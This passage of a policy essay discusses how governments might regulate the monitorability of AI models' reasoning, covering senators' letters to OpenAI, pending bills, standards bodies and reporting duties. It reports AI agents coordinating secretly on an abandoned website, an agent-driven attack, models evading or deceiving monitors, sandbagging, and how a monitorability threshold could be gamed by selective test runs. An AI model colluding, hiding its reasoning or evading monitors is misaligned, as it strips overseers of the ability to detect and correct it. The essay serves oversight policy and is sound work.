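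Under a separate voluntary scheme, an executive order of 2 June asks companies to submit advanced models to the government up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (Axios, 2026) reports that Altman called the review of Astra a "productive process". Outsiders can't judge how much the review examined, because the White House declined to publish the framework for these evaluations (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

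The federal government can act forcefully even without a statute on AI safety. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that the government made Anthropic suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. Five Democratic senators objected to this "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" and asked for a framework in law. They have a point, because with published criteria developers would know what they have to show, and whether and how a model's monitorability affects the decision.

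### Proposals in Congress and from industry

Congress has mostly asked questions so far. On 10 September, Senator Chris Van Hollen wrote to OpenAI about Astra's reduced monitorability and its ability to carry out cyberattacks. He asked the company to explain publicly what risk standards it had used to approve the model and whether US agencies had evaluated it. He also asked about further safety incidents and requested technical information for the standards institute NIST and two security agencies. He wrote that OpenAI should immediately stop offering its models to the public if it couldn't prove they were monitorable enough to be safe.

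A day earlier, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) had sent Altman a letter with more specific questions about the reasoning itself, including how OpenAI had assessed the effect of "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth" on oversight and record-keeping. Blumenthal also asked about nearly 20,000 posts that outside researchers had found on an abandoned German website, where agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had coordinated for weeks. He quoted an OpenAI employee who had told *Time* that "related incidents have been happening for a while". If that is true, the public and probably most regulators have seen only some of the incidents.

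The two letters put pressure on OpenAI but don't bind it. Several bills would:

- The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Blumenthal sponsors with the Republican Josh Hawley, would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and bar companies from releasing advanced systems that haven't gone through it.
- The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal, would require leading developers to embed outside evaluators in their development work. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that OpenAI supports it.
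- A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal regulator has set safety rules, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026).
- The AI Kill Switch Act followed the Hugging Face attack in July. A kill switch would still need monitoring to tell somebody when to use it.

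The FRONTIER Act looks the most useful for overseeing reasoning, because evaluators with a legal right of access could examine architecture and raw chains of thought without negotiating for each file. Whether it improves on the present contracts would depend on the details of that right. None of these bills seems close to passing. Duball writes that Trump opposes federal legislation and that House Speaker Mike Johnson said rapid progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier House report.

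In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private, federally supervised organisation that American brokerage firms must join. By September, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before deployment. Elon Musk suggested instead that rival companies, including Chinese ones, test each other's models.

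A standards body could agree on common tests of monitorability faster than Congress could, and hire people who understand them. But if membership were voluntary, the body would have little authority over developers, who could leave after a bad result. Brokers obey the financial body because they can't stay in business without it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", such as mandatory repairs when a model fails.

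### Should the law require readable reasoning?

Van Hollen demanded that OpenAI either prove its models can be monitored or withdraw them, which comes close to a mandate. If the demand were law, a developer could release a model only after showing that people or monitors can oversee its reasoning.

Supporters of a mandate argue that no other measure will hold up under competition, because a developer that accepts the monitorability tax can lose business to a rival that doesn't. OpenAI's release of Astra and Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge to pause fit this argument fairly well. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, thinks the risks won't fall without legal liability, regulation and a change in "the race dynamics".

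Some developers want binding rules as well. In September, OpenAI's Chris Lehane called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation that can evolve as the technology does", according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). The rules OpenAI proposes include testing standards, independent assessments and incident reporting, but not a duty to keep models' reasoning readable, which would restrict OpenAI more than almost any other rule.

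The main objection to a legal minimum score for monitorability is that nobody can yet measure it well enough to set one. OpenAI had to correct its own sandbagging result after publishing it, and the leading companies' tests can't be compared with one another. Random error alone could make a threshold easy to evade. Suppose a law sets a minimum score of 0.55, a model's true score is 0.52, and each run of the test has a standard error of 0.05. The model passes a single run about 27% of the time. A developer that runs the test four times and submits only the best result will pass about 72% of the time.

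A regulator can fix that problem by requiring the average of all four runs, which cuts the chance of passing to about 12%. The choice of test is a harder problem. Astra's reasoning was nearly as informative as Sol's in some environments and much less so in others, so a developer could meet almost any average by choosing the right mix of tasks. A legislature would have to decide which kinds of misbehaviour matter most, and the answer may change with every generation of models.

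Another objection is that a mandate would write a temporary technique into law. Reading chains of thought works because of how today's models reason. If researchers learn to read models' internal activity reliably, a rule that requires written reasoning might block a design that is easier to oversee. It could also preserve written reasoning that is no longer useful, since Astra's remarks about sunlight on a desk would satisfy a law that simply required a chain of thought. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring a result, such as monitors catching a certain share of planted sabotage, and letting developers choose the method. But the rule would then depend even more on good measurement.

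Critics also warn that developers would move the work abroad. This is less likely with rules that apply to models sold in a market, as the EU AI Act does, because they cover foreign developers too and few companies would give up American or European customers to avoid an audit. Training and internal use, where monitoring failed in July, are much easier to move. Customers might also turn to Chinese models, but the five senators who wrote to the administration attributed that risk to sudden, unexplained restrictions. Clear rules might reassure those customers.

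An understanding with China would weaken the objection further. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Even rivals benefit from being able to warn each other about escaped agents. But the dialogue doesn't limit what either country's developers may build, and it provides no way to check whether Chinese models reason in readable text. The two countries could start by using it to agree on common tests, since they could exchange scores without revealing their models' architectures.

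The objections are strong enough to rule out a fixed minimum score for now, but they are much weaker against a requirement to measure monitorability and publish the results. Immature measures improve when many people use and criticise them, and a disclosure rule is easy to amend when a better test is developed.

### Duties short of a mandate

Incident reporting is the easiest place to start because California, New York and the EU already have laws requiring it. Those laws could add a lower category for near misses, in which a model disabled, deceived or got around a monitor without causing serious harm. Developers could file these reports confidentially, so that disclosing a small failure doesn't cause a scandal. The message board would have qualified in May, when the team noticed it. If another developer had reported something similar, a regulator could have warned OpenAI that agents use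 shared servers in this way.

A large fall in monitorability could also trigger a report, even without an incident. For example, a developer might have to notify the regulator if the share of planted sabotage that monitors catch is at least 15 percentage points lower for a new model than for its predecessor on the same tests. Regulators would then learn of the change before release rather than from a system card on launch day. The industry wouldn't need to agree on a common score, because the rule would compare each developer's models only with its own earlier ones.

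A law could require developers to justify opaque designs, which would make the burden of proof that Shah and Dragan proposed a legal duty. Suppose a developer plans a model with five times the opaque serial depth of its current one. Before training, the developer would have to tell the regulator in confidence what it expects to gain, how it will test the effect on oversight, and what it will do if the tests go badly. The regulator would have 30 days to object.

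The developer would test whether its monitors still worked on the finished model before its staff used it widely. If monitors caught 80% of planted sabotage with the old design and only 60% with the new one, the developer would have to restrict the model's use or show that another safeguard, such as activation probes, made up the difference. The developer could still build the model, but it couldn't adopt an opaque design without anyone outside the company knowing.

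One drawback of this duty is that regulators would hold valuable secrets and need scarce, expensive staff who can understand them. If the staff aren't good enough, they may accept every filing, and companies will learn to write filings that look impressive. The duty also wouldn't cover losses of monitorability from other causes, such as better pre-training, so it works best alongside the report on falling scores. Still, OpenAI already documents why it accepts the risks of each model and when that reasoning would fail. Adding the effect of a new architecture to that document, and showing it to a regulator early enough to make a difference, would be a fairly small extension.

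Courts may also create incentives before legislatures do. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack under a California computer crime law, and that the plaintiffs argue OpenAI is responsible even if its agents acted autonomously. If courts accept this, developers will have a financial reason to catch misbehaving agents early. But the recorded reasoning that helps a developer do this could also become evidence against the developer in court, so a company might prefer to record less. Legislators could prevent that by requiring developers to preserve the reasoning and action logs of their most capable agents for a fixed period.
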